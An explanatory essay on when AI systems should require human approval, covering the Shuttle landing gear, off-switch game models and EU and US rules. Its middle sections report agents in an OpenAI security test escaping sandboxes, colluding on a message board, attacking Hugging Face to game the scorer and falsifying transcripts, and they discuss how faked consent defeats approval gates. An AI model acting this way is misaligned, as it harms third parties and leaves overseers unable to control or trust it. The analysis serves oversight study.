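# Requiring human operators in AI systems: what the requirement protects and what it costs in reliability and response time

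## What it means for a system to require a human

Designers build some automated systems so that they cannot act, or cannot continue, until a person does something, such as take a seat, approve a proposal, turn a key or put their hands back on the wheel. The practice is far older than artificial intelligence. It has become a question of AI policy because AI systems now carry out whole tasks, such as driving a taxi or writing and running software, that their designers cannot fully verify in advance, and making the system wait for a person looks like an obvious precaution. But people are sometimes late, distracted, busy or absent, and a system that depends on them is then slow or useless.

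Lawmakers and standards bodies mostly call the subject "human oversight", the term used in the EU's AI Act and several voluntary frameworks. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that such texts may turn vague and inconsistent ideas into rules, since their drafters use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably. A narrower term avoids some of this confusion.

A system requires a human for an action if it cannot take or continue that action unless the human does something. We can test this by removing the person, in imagination or in fact, and seeing whether the action can still happen. The test has to name an action because the answer can differ between functions of the same machine. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as a machine plus a person who checks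 its products, or as a single system that includes the person. Under either description, the line can still make products without the inspector, but whether it can ship them depends on the factory's rule about unchecked goods. The inspector may therefore well be required for shipping the products, though not for making them.

### Four forms of the requirement

The requirement comes in four forms, which differ mainly in when the person has to act.

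- Presence on board. A ride-on lawnmower has a switch under the seat, and the engine cuts out when the driver stands up. The driver need not decide anything, but has to be there the whole time.
- Approval of each action. A bank holds a large online payment until the account holder confirms it on a phone. The point at which the system pauses for a yes or no is an approval gate. A software assistant that cannot delete a file without the user's consent has one too.
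- A key or code that enables the system. A car will not start without its key, and one turn of the key covers everything the car does until the engine stops.
- Takeover at the system's limits. Many cars can hold a lane on the motorway but hand the steering back when the lane markings give out. The driver is then a fallback operator, a person who must take over when the system reaches its limits.

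A single machine can combine several of these. A car with lane-keeping needs a key to start, and most models also need a driver in the seat.

### What the requirement is not

An override lets a person stop or correct a system that would otherwise act without them. A driver can end cruise control by touching the brake, but if the driver does nothing, the car keeps its speed. An override differs from a required human in what happens when nobody responds. Suppose a banking app displays either "confirm to send" or "sending in ten seconds, tap to cancel". The user can prevent the payment in either design, but if their phone is in another room, the app sends the money only under the second.

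Specialists often describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines a human in the loop as one who takes an active part in the system's work, and a human on the loop as one who supervises and steps in only when necessary. A system with its human out of the loop runs without direct human intervention. A human on the loop can normally override the system but is not required for it to run. The term "in the loop" also covers some people whose contribution the system could do without.

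Plain inability is harder to separate from the requirement because it passes the removal test. A washing machine washes nothing until somebody loads it, but nobody designed that as a safeguard. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the machine would do the job if its designers dropped the requirement. The bank's computers would send an unconfirmed payment, while the empty washing machine would still wash nothing.

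Takeover at the limits is partly an inability and partly a requirement. The car returns steering to the driver because it cannot steer reliably without lane markings. But engineers chose how faint the markings must become before this happens, and to that extent they are holding back a system that could have continued. The cause makes no difference to someone waiting behind a stopped car, but it does affect the remedy, because an inability takes more engineering to fix, while a requirement ends when somebody decides to end it.

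### What the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person's answer can change what the system does. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. In their model the human is that source. A query counts as real only if the program can branch on the answer and at least two branches lead to different sets of possible outputs. Being able to press an emergency stop does not make a query real.

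This gives them three types. In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or halt it. In endpoint action, the program makes exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In involved interaction, it makes several queries, possibly with no preset limit, and the work passes back and forth. Their example is a route planner in a car, which might offer the driver one route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring), offer a choice among several routes (endpoint action), or consult the driver throughout, on everything from where and when to travel to the number of stops (involved interaction). They add that the mathematics does not determine which design suits a human being. Twenty yes-or-no questions can make the same selection as one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options, but the person would then face a list of more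 than a million entries.

The classification groups together cases that the removal test separates. A driver who must accept the single route before the car will move is a required human, while a driver who can only cancel the route once the car is under way holds an override. Both are trivial monitors in the scheme, which does not distinguish input the machine requested from input the person volunteered. The model also leaves out time. Its oracle answers instantly by definition, so the model cannot represent a late or missing answer. Chiodo and colleagues do, however, list insufficient reaction time and delayed notification among the ways that real arrangements fail.

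Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight mainly by timing. Control consists of operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight is either review after the fact or policy and governance work, and it operates through detection, repair and incentives. Under this division, a required human is a means of control, and so is an override used in time. An auditor who reads the logs a month later provides oversight, and the logged actions would have happened without the auditor. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, because a person who spots an anomaly needs some means of stopping it. They also note that some machinery, such as a fuel-injector pump, runs too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand.

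They sharply criticize having an employee approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made, which they call a "veneer of human oversight". Such an employee can still be a required human in the strict sense, since nothing proceeds without their approval. But effective control takes the information, time, skill and power to change the outcome, which a required human may lack.

### The Space Shuttle's landing gear

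The Space Shuttle, which NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, is a good test of the definition because it could almost land itself. The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, returned from space as a glider and had one attempt at the runway. *Space Shuttle autoland design*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, describes an automatic landing system that came on at 10,000 feet, flew a 19-degree glide slope down to 2,000 feet, reduced the slope to 1.5 degrees and brought the main wheels to touchdown.

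Commanders normally took over well before that, at about the speed of sound according to AOPA's *No Go-Around*, a 1999 article from an association of private pilots. The article adds that commanders enjoyed what little flying a mission gave them. In a recorded question session, a member of the public asked whether the Shuttle could land without a crew. NASA (2005) answered, "The crew is required for landing", and explained that the commander takes over the flying about midway down. By the removal test, this answer is correct but the explanation doesn't support it, because in theory the computers could do that flying.

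NASA had grounds for not relying on them. In a 1992 note reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA Lessons Learned* (2003), an engineer wrote that no flight had fully tested the automatic approach. On STS-3, the Shuttle's third mission, the crew left the system engaged down to 125 feet, where the commander took over as planned. The craft was on course, but the pilot had difficulty getting "into the loop" and the situation became uncomfortable. The engineer recommended testing the automatic system all the way to wheel stop.

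The Shuttle's computers could not press certain switches. In *Autonomous Space Shuttle* (2003), Siders and Smith, two employees of the Shuttle contractor United Space Alliance, count six switches for starting the auxiliary power units (which drove the hydraulics), two for the probes that measured airspeed and altitude late in the descent, and two for the landing gear. The gear switches were guarded push-buttons, one to arm the system and one to lower the wheels. *Independent Orbiter Assessment* (O'Donnell and Weissinger, 1988), a review for NASA after the Challenger accident, describes landing hardware with few links to the orbiter's other systems and mostly direct wiring from the control to the equipment. Without a crew to lower the wheels, the orbiter would have reached the runway with them up, even if its guidance had been perfect.

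NASA may have kept the gear in human hands for fear that a computer would lower it too soon. O'Donnell and Weissinger note that the gear could retract only while ground equipment supported the orbiter, so a premature release was irreversible. The gear doors carried heat-shield tiles, and open doors would have exposed the wheel wells to the heat of re-entry. To prevent an accidental release, a hydraulic valve stayed closed through the mission. During the descent, the computers opened it only after the orbiter had slowed to 800 feet per second (about 545 miles an hour), so that any accidental release would happen as late and at as low a speed as possible.

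Still, these facts explain the guards and the valve better than they explain the manual buttons. NASA trusted software to open the valve, and Siders and Smith treat the two gear switches like any other item on a list of things to automate. The buttons may have been manual as much because the Shuttle always flew with a crew, which left little reason to wire them to a computer.

The loss of Columbia and its crew in 2003 gave NASA a reason to make the Space Shuttle able to land without a crew. If a later orbiter was damaged during launch, its crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue, but the orbiter could not land without them. Bergin (2006) reports in *RCO* that the plan was to let the orbiter fall into the Pacific, at a cost he puts at a couple of billion dollars. As late as February 2006, NASA spokesman Kyle Herring told Bergin's publication that the Shuttle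 could not return uncrewed, though engineers were working on that capability.

*Shuttle to Carry Tools for Repair and Remote-Control Landing* (Malik, 2006) describes a 28-foot cable that ran from an electronics bay on the Space Shuttle's middeck to the flight-deck controls. With the cable in place, controllers in Houston could start the power units, deploy the air data probe, lower the landing gear and release the drag chute. Discovery first carried it on STS-121 in July 2006. NASA then kept it on the space station until the Shuttle programme ended, and never had to use it.

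Such a small fix suggests that lowering the gear had never required a pilot's judgement. The orbiter needed its crew for that step because of how its builders had wired it. According to Malik, the cable moved the task from the cockpit to mission control, so the step still required a person, and the radio link became part of the landing system.

Siders and Smith had proposed going further by sorting the crew's functions according to how long each could wait. Actions tied to an exact moment would run on board with no ground involvement. Actions with several possible windows would run automatically after a command from the ground, and controllers would perform by hand only what they could delay without penalty. Siders and Smith doubted that anyone could easily automate the crew's ability to notice and handle the unexpected, so in that respect the Shuttle needed its crew because automation could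 not do the job. They warned that an uncrewed Shuttle would spare lives but might be more likely to be lost.

### Two ways to fail

Lowering the landing gear at the wrong time could have destroyed an orbiter. If the gear came down in orbit, it would stay down through re-entry. If it came down too late, the orbiter would touch down before the gear had locked. The gear took up to ten seconds to extend and lock, and the procedure had the crew press the button at least fifteen seconds before touchdown, which left about five seconds in case they pressed it late.

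Any system that requires a human can fail by acting when it should not or by not acting when it should. Requiring a person's action protects against the first failure because the system does nothing whenever the person fails to act. With an override, the system continues instead. The plan to let a damaged orbiter fall into the sea because no one would be on board to press a few switches is an example of the second failure. Another is the robotaxis that stood still in San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout while they waited for remote staff to answer.

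The harm from inaction depends on whether the system has a safe state, a condition it can hold with little risk and without further action. A bank payment can wait overnight and a car can often wait at the kerb, but a glider a few hundred feet above the runway cannot wait. The value of requiring a human therefore depends on how often the person stops a harmful action, how often the person is missing when a good action is due, and how serious the harmful action or the missed one would be for the particular machine.

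## Why designers build the requirement in

Designers make a system wait for a person mainly because they fear losing control of it. People have lost control of a system when they can no longer stop, correct or redirect it in time to prevent serious harm. The argument from that fear to a required human has four premises:

1. Nobody can fully verify the system's goals or competence before it acts.
2. Some of the errors it could make are irreversible.
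3. A person whose consent the system needs can prevent an action by withholding that consent.
4. Withholding consent costs less than letting a serious error through.

If all four hold, designers should make the system wait for a person's consent, at least before any action that could do irreversible harm.

An override would reduce reliability and slow responses less than a requirement, but it does nothing if the person fails to notice the problem or reacts too late. A requirement still stops the action in those cases, because the system needs someone's consent before it acts. An override can also fail if the system resists, for instance by hiding its activity or disabling the switch. (The off-switch game is a simple mathematical model of when a machine would have reason to leave the switch alone.) A requirement has less of an advantage against resistance, because a system that could disable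 a switch might also be able to fake consent.

### Wiener and Samuel

Human slowness was already central to the problem in Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His example was a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it.

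Wiener saw slow understanding as a problem alongside slow reactions. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to switch it off, but the owner learns too late that there is a reason to. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the body sends no reliable signals about its position.

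He also worried that a machine might learn the wrong goal. Engineers might one day let learning machines control the launch of nuclear weapons. These machines would have to learn from war games, since nobody could train them on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might follow a strategy that won on points but led to the country's destruction.

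Wiener wrote that where an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we cannot step in, we had better be quite sure that the machine's purpose is the one we really want. He did not conclude that machines should wait for permission. An approval gate makes the machine as slow as the person, which removes the danger Wiener described but also gives up much of what made the machine worth building.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a famous program that learned to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. He insisted, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

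Wiener had already rejected this view, pointing to checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Samuel was describing where a machine's goals come from, while Wiener was concerned with whether anyone could tell in time what would follow from them. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a programmer can supply every rule and still be surprised by the subsidiary intentions.

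In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still described Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation as an "obsession".

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A much-discussed real example of this worry came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and using software tools. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

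Nobody had told the agents to attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they looked for other ways to pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This is close to Wiener's war game. It also fits Samuel's description, since people had given the agents the goal of passing the test, but that did not help anyone foresee the attack.

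People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a security test. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the internal software store they were using to pass messages. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

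Agents had a new message board running the next day, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

OpenAI's override therefore failed mainly because the staff did not understand what they had found, rather than because they lacked time. On 27 June they had the power to stop the run, and agents did not begin the activity that led to Hugging Face until eleven days later. The failure resembles Wiener's example of ataxia more than his example of a car crash. Stopping that run might not have been enough, since the attack came from tests that OpenAI started later.

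### Could a person have approved every action?

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds to judge each action, reviewing them all would take about 147 hours. Two reviewers on duty around the clock could just about have kept up with the average rate, but not with the busiest hours.

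But investigators picked out those 17,600 actions only afterwards. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and reviewers at the time would have had to check everything the agents did. If, for illustration, 20,000 agents each took 100 actions, checking them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17,000 hours. That would occupy about 150 reviewers working without a break for the same four and a half days. Most of the actions would be harmless, and the reviewers would have to spot the exceptions.

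It would be more realistic for a person to review fewer actions, such as only an agent's attempts to reach the internet. But OpenAI had already blocked internet access for many of these agents, and they found a way around the block, so an approval step on the official route would have received no requests.

The remaining decision is whether to start or restart a whole run. People made that decision on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for the response approved a restart. They did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant, and those facts might have changed their minds. A formal approval step would have helped only if it had required someone to gather those facts first.

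OpenAI responded by seeking safeguards that work at the agents' speed, rather than requiring a person to approve each action. For now, automated monitors page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average rate of the July attack, about 80 more actions could occur in that time. The company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no person involved. A restart would still need a person's approval, and the company is writing clearer rules on who may give it.

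OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That figure is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check the company's claims.

The company also withheld consent on a much larger scale. By late August it had paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release and had put its largest planned run on hold. In September it stopped training its most capable models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the pause to a research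 model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed.

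### Objections to the premises

Few people would dispute that AI systems cannot be fully verified (premise 1), but neither can surgeons or pilots. We let them work based on their training, test results and track record, and we could do the same for machines.

The reply is that a record is evidence about the conditions that produced it, and an AI model's behaviour can change a great deal with its surroundings. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of security test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, so good behaviour in ChatGPT told OpenAI little about behaviour in the test. Still, this reply does not support a permanent requirement, only one that designers relax as a record builds up under stable conditions.

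Most software mistakes are reversible, so premise 2 does not cover them. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or replace a stolen password, and repairing such damage is cheaper than having someone approve every step. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the premise requires consent only before actions that could cause irreversible errors.

It is hard to tell which actions are irreversible. In May an agent left a note in the internal software store asking whether other agents had a missing file. A reviewer who saw only that step would probably have approved it, but the note was one of the first messages on what became the board. Many steps that each look easy to undo may together cause harm that nobody can undo, so sorting actions by reversibility will miss some of the dangerous ones.

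Premise 3 is more fragile than it looks because it assumes that the system can neither act without the person's consent nor counterfeit it. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. All of these were small-scale tests, and the investigators thought the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Even so, a reviewer who relied on such a record might have approved one command while the agent ran another.

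Designers can respond by putting the means of consent beyond the system's reach. The Shuttle's computers could not lower the landing gear because they were not wired to do so, and coded locks on nuclear weapons rely on a similar separation. This separation is harder to achieve with software agents, whose approval gates are themselves software and often run on the same network. Engineers therefore have to make the premise true for each system, and even then it establishes only that a person *can* refuse, not that they would recognise an action they should refuse.

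An objection to premise 4 is that waiting can be the worse mistake. A ship's crew under missile attack may have less time than it takes to consider a request, and if they respond too late, the result is as irreversible as any error by the machine. The argument therefore holds only when the system has a safe state.

Developers can safely pause the training of a new AI model because a half-trained model does no harm while it sits on a disk. OpenAI reports that its pauses caused significant cost and delay, but the company used the September pause to find flaws that agents could have exploited. The case for pausing is strongest when the delay provides information as well as time.

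### What the rules require

Lawmakers have adopted parts of this argument, but they more often require that a person be able to override a system than that a person approve its decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. An employer could meet these requirements even if the software ranked thousands of applicants without a person approving any of the rankings.

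The article sets a true requirement for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The four premises fit this case well. Such systems make false matches, a wrongful arrest is hard to remedy, and a second look usually takes little time or effort. The second person may also catch a false match that the first accepts too readily, provided that they do not both defer to the machine. However, EU or national law can waive the check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

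These duties do not apply yet. Under an amending law that came into force in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is less strict about when a person must act. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment beforehand, when deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, instead of approving each shot.

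Most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. One exception covers the local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that leave very little time to respond or in which many weapons arrive at once. An operator supervises the weapon and can intervene, and the weapon may select only equipment, not people, as targets. These weapons skip the senior review but must still allow for human judgement. The department therefore accepts an operator who can override the weapon, instead of one who must consent first, where waiting for consent could get the crew killed.

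US policy may move further in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns future warfare. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

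### Motives other than control

People also defend required humans for reasons that have little to do with losing control, and evidence about accidents does not settle those.

One reason is legal responsibility. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to software functions critical to security or safety. The approval is partly a safety check, but developers also remain fully accountable for whatever the AI writes, a rule that would have a point even if the code were always correct. Legal responsibility justifies requiring a human only if that person could have changed the outcome, because otherwise the requirement only supplies an operator to blame. Anyone defending the requirement on this ground must also explain why it would not be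 enough to hold the company liable, which requires no human approval.

Another reason to require a human operator is public confidence. An employee riding in a robotaxi may reassure passengers even if the employee could do very little in an emergency. If the purpose is reassurance, the requirement should be judged by what passengers believe and whether they are right to believe it. A company misleads its customers if it uses the employee's presence to win their trust while knowing that the employee could not prevent a crash.

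Requiring a human operator can also protect jobs. A union that wants a person in the cab of every automated truck may be protecting its members' livelihoods. That aim is legitimate even if the trucks drive safely on their own, so the union does not need to show that the person prevents accidents. But the proposal has to be compared with other ways of protecting drivers' incomes, such as severance pay or retraining.

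The moral objection to machines deciding on force may be the hardest to answer with data. Someone who believes that only a person should decide to kill another person will not change their mind on learning that a machine makes fewer mistakes. The same belief sets a high standard for the human, since an officer who approves a list of targets at a glance has hardly made a decision. It applies much less to a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which may be one reason the exception in Directive 3000.09 covers equipment and not people.

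## When deferring to a person pays

A small game-theory model helps us work out when it is worth making a machine wait for consent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot considering a single action and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first and can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

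Let U be the value of the action to the human, negative if the action does harm, and let switching the robot off be worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[U], the average of U. If it waits and the human permits the action only when U is positive, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], the same average with every loss replaced by zero.

Suppose an AI system runs a factory's cooling plant and proposes a new setting whenever the temperature drifts. With probability p = 0.9 the proposal is good and gains G = 10. Otherwise it is bad and loses B = 50. (These numbers are invented.) If the system acts alone, it gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per proposal on average. If it defers to an engineer who always judges correctly, the engineer blocks every bad proposal and the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 5 is the average damage the engineer prevents.

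Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting or switching off. Acting yields U, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields whichever is larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot make a rational choice worse on average. Here the information is the human's answer, which shows whether U is positive. If lightning threw the switch instead, the outcome would be unrelated to U, and deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

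The gain from deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more reliable. If 99% of the cooling system's proposals were good, acting alone would be worth 9.4 and deferring would be worth 9.9. If all of them were good, the two would be worth the same.

### Approvers who make mistakes

Real approvers let some bad actions through and block some good ones. Let the catch rate q be the share of bad proposals the engineer refuses, and r the share of good proposals they refuse. Deferring is then worth 9(1 − r) − 5(1 − q) on average, which beats acting alone if 5q > 9r. An engineer who refuses 80% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones raises the average from 4 to 7.55. Approving everything leaves it at 4, and deciding by coin toss lowers it to 2.

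Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by setting the chance that the person permits an action at 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>). This chance rises smoothly with U, from near 0 for very harmful actions to near 1 for very good ones, and a larger β means a more erratic human. At β = 10, our engineer would approve 73% of the good proposals and under 1% of the bad ones, making deferral worth about 6.5. At β = 50, the engineer would approve 55% of the good proposals and 27% of the bad ones, and deferral would be worth only 3.6, less than acting alone.

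This formula favors deferring to a person because it assumes that people make mistakes least often when the stakes are highest. An approver who has said yes to hundreds of routine requests may miss a dangerous one, and the only way to know how often that happens is to measure how many dangerous requests approvers catch in practice.

When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can write the gain from deferring as

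σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the overrulings are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were, like the lightning. The robot gains by deferring when it is very unsure and the human's answer depends strongly on how good the action actually is.

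Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and a toddler who presses a big red off switch reveals almost nothing about how well the car is driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

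Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it always defers, lowers the value it can produce, and that the loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from. A machine that is uncertain about everything is also bad at choosing what to propose.

### The cost of waiting and of absence

The off-switch game treats the human's answer as free and certain to arrive. We can drop both assumptions by adding a delay cost c, an availability a (the share of requests that find someone able to answer) and a loss L when nobody attends to the problem. Requiring the engineer's approval is then worth

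V = a[pG(1 − r) − (1 − p)B(1 − q) − c] − (1 − a)L.

This formula is only an illustration and comes from none of the published models. It counts a refusal as 0 because the engineer then deals with the temperature in some other way. Silence costs L because the system cannot act and nobody else does. With L = 100, the results are:

| Arrangement | Average value |
|---|---|
| System acts alone | 4.00 |
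| Perfect approver, always present | 9.00 |
| Perfect approver, present 95% of the time | 3.55 |
| Approver with q = 0.8, r = 0.05 and c = 0.5, always present | 7.05 |
| The same approver, present 95% of the time | 1.70 |

An engineer who never makes a mistake is therefore worse than no engineer if they miss one request in twenty. To break even, they must be available about 95.4% of the time, which allows 66 minutes away a day if requests arrive evenly around the clock. The less accurate engineer must be available about 97.2% of the time.

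These thresholds depend heavily on L. If the plant can safely hold its present state, so that L = 0, a perfect approver needs to answer only 44% of requests to be worth having. The thresholds also depend on how often the machine's proposals are good. If 99% are good and L is again 100, a perfect approver has to be available about 99.5% of the time, and any delay cost above 0.5 makes even an approver who is always present a net loss. A requirement that made sense when a system was new may therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the approver gets no worse.

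The same arithmetic can strongly favour the requirement. If the loss from a bad action were 2,000 instead of 50, acting alone would be worth −191, and even an approver who never answered would be better, at −100. The comparison is also too favourable to the machine, since it assumes that a system acting alone never breaks down and that its designers know p. They usually have to estimate p from the machine's record, and a few disasters could change the estimate a lot, even if none has happened yet.

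The original game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine tries to serve a person whose goals it must infer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens when getting people's answers has a downside, when people make mistakes and when the game lasts more than one round. A small change of any of these kinds can produce a machine that resists correction. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating acceptance of correction as a matter of degree, since behaviour that falls short of the ideal might still prevent the worst outcomes.

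### What the approver knows

The engineer has so far known everything needed to judge a proposal, but a system often has information that its approver lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem with an example about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. An AI assistant has a program that will delete the files. The program is either of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or of a modern type, made for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the program has these values:

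| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing about the program from the request. An unknown program is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones. The user then knows that any program the assistant asks about is modern and refuses it on version 1.0, which raises the average to 1.75. Garber and colleagues conclude that even a machine that shares a rational person's goals can have reason not to wait for that person's decision.

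The assistant could fix this by reporting which program it has. The user could then decide every case correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever a machine can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is compatible with the best results. In practice, this makes the content of an approval request as important as the approver's right to refuse it.

But partial improvements in what the user knows or what the assistant can communicate can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan always gives the user the final say, and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the best plan has the assistant run one type of program without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which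 an assistant that always waits for the user hardly ever does so once it can send one extra kind of message.

In all these cases, the assistant defers less because this gives the user a better result. Garber and colleagues still see a risk, because the payoffs in a model may leave out things people care about, and a machine that acts without consulting the person to maximise those payoffs could do harm. Their results assume free answers, a single round, shared payoffs and (mostly) a rational user who draws the right conclusion from being asked. The researchers do not know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

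### Obedience and second-guessing

A machine that learns from a person's instructions may eventually predict what they want more accurately than it could from their next instruction alone. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot an order in each round and a robot that may ignore it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far and does what seems best. If its model of the human is correct, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and the two behave identically only if the human never errs.

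In simulations with ten possible actions, the inferring robot gained more reward and obeyed less as it learned. Eventually it followed an order only when the order was the best choice. The robot could improve more on the orders of more erratic humans, but it took longer to do so because those orders were noisier evidence.

These gains can turn into losses if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The robot then disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. Including irrelevant factors is less dangerous because it makes the robot more obedient than it needs to be. Milli and colleagues therefore propose a trial period in which the robot always obeys while checking whether the orders fit its model. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without a trial when the model was incomplete, and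 equally well when the model was complete.

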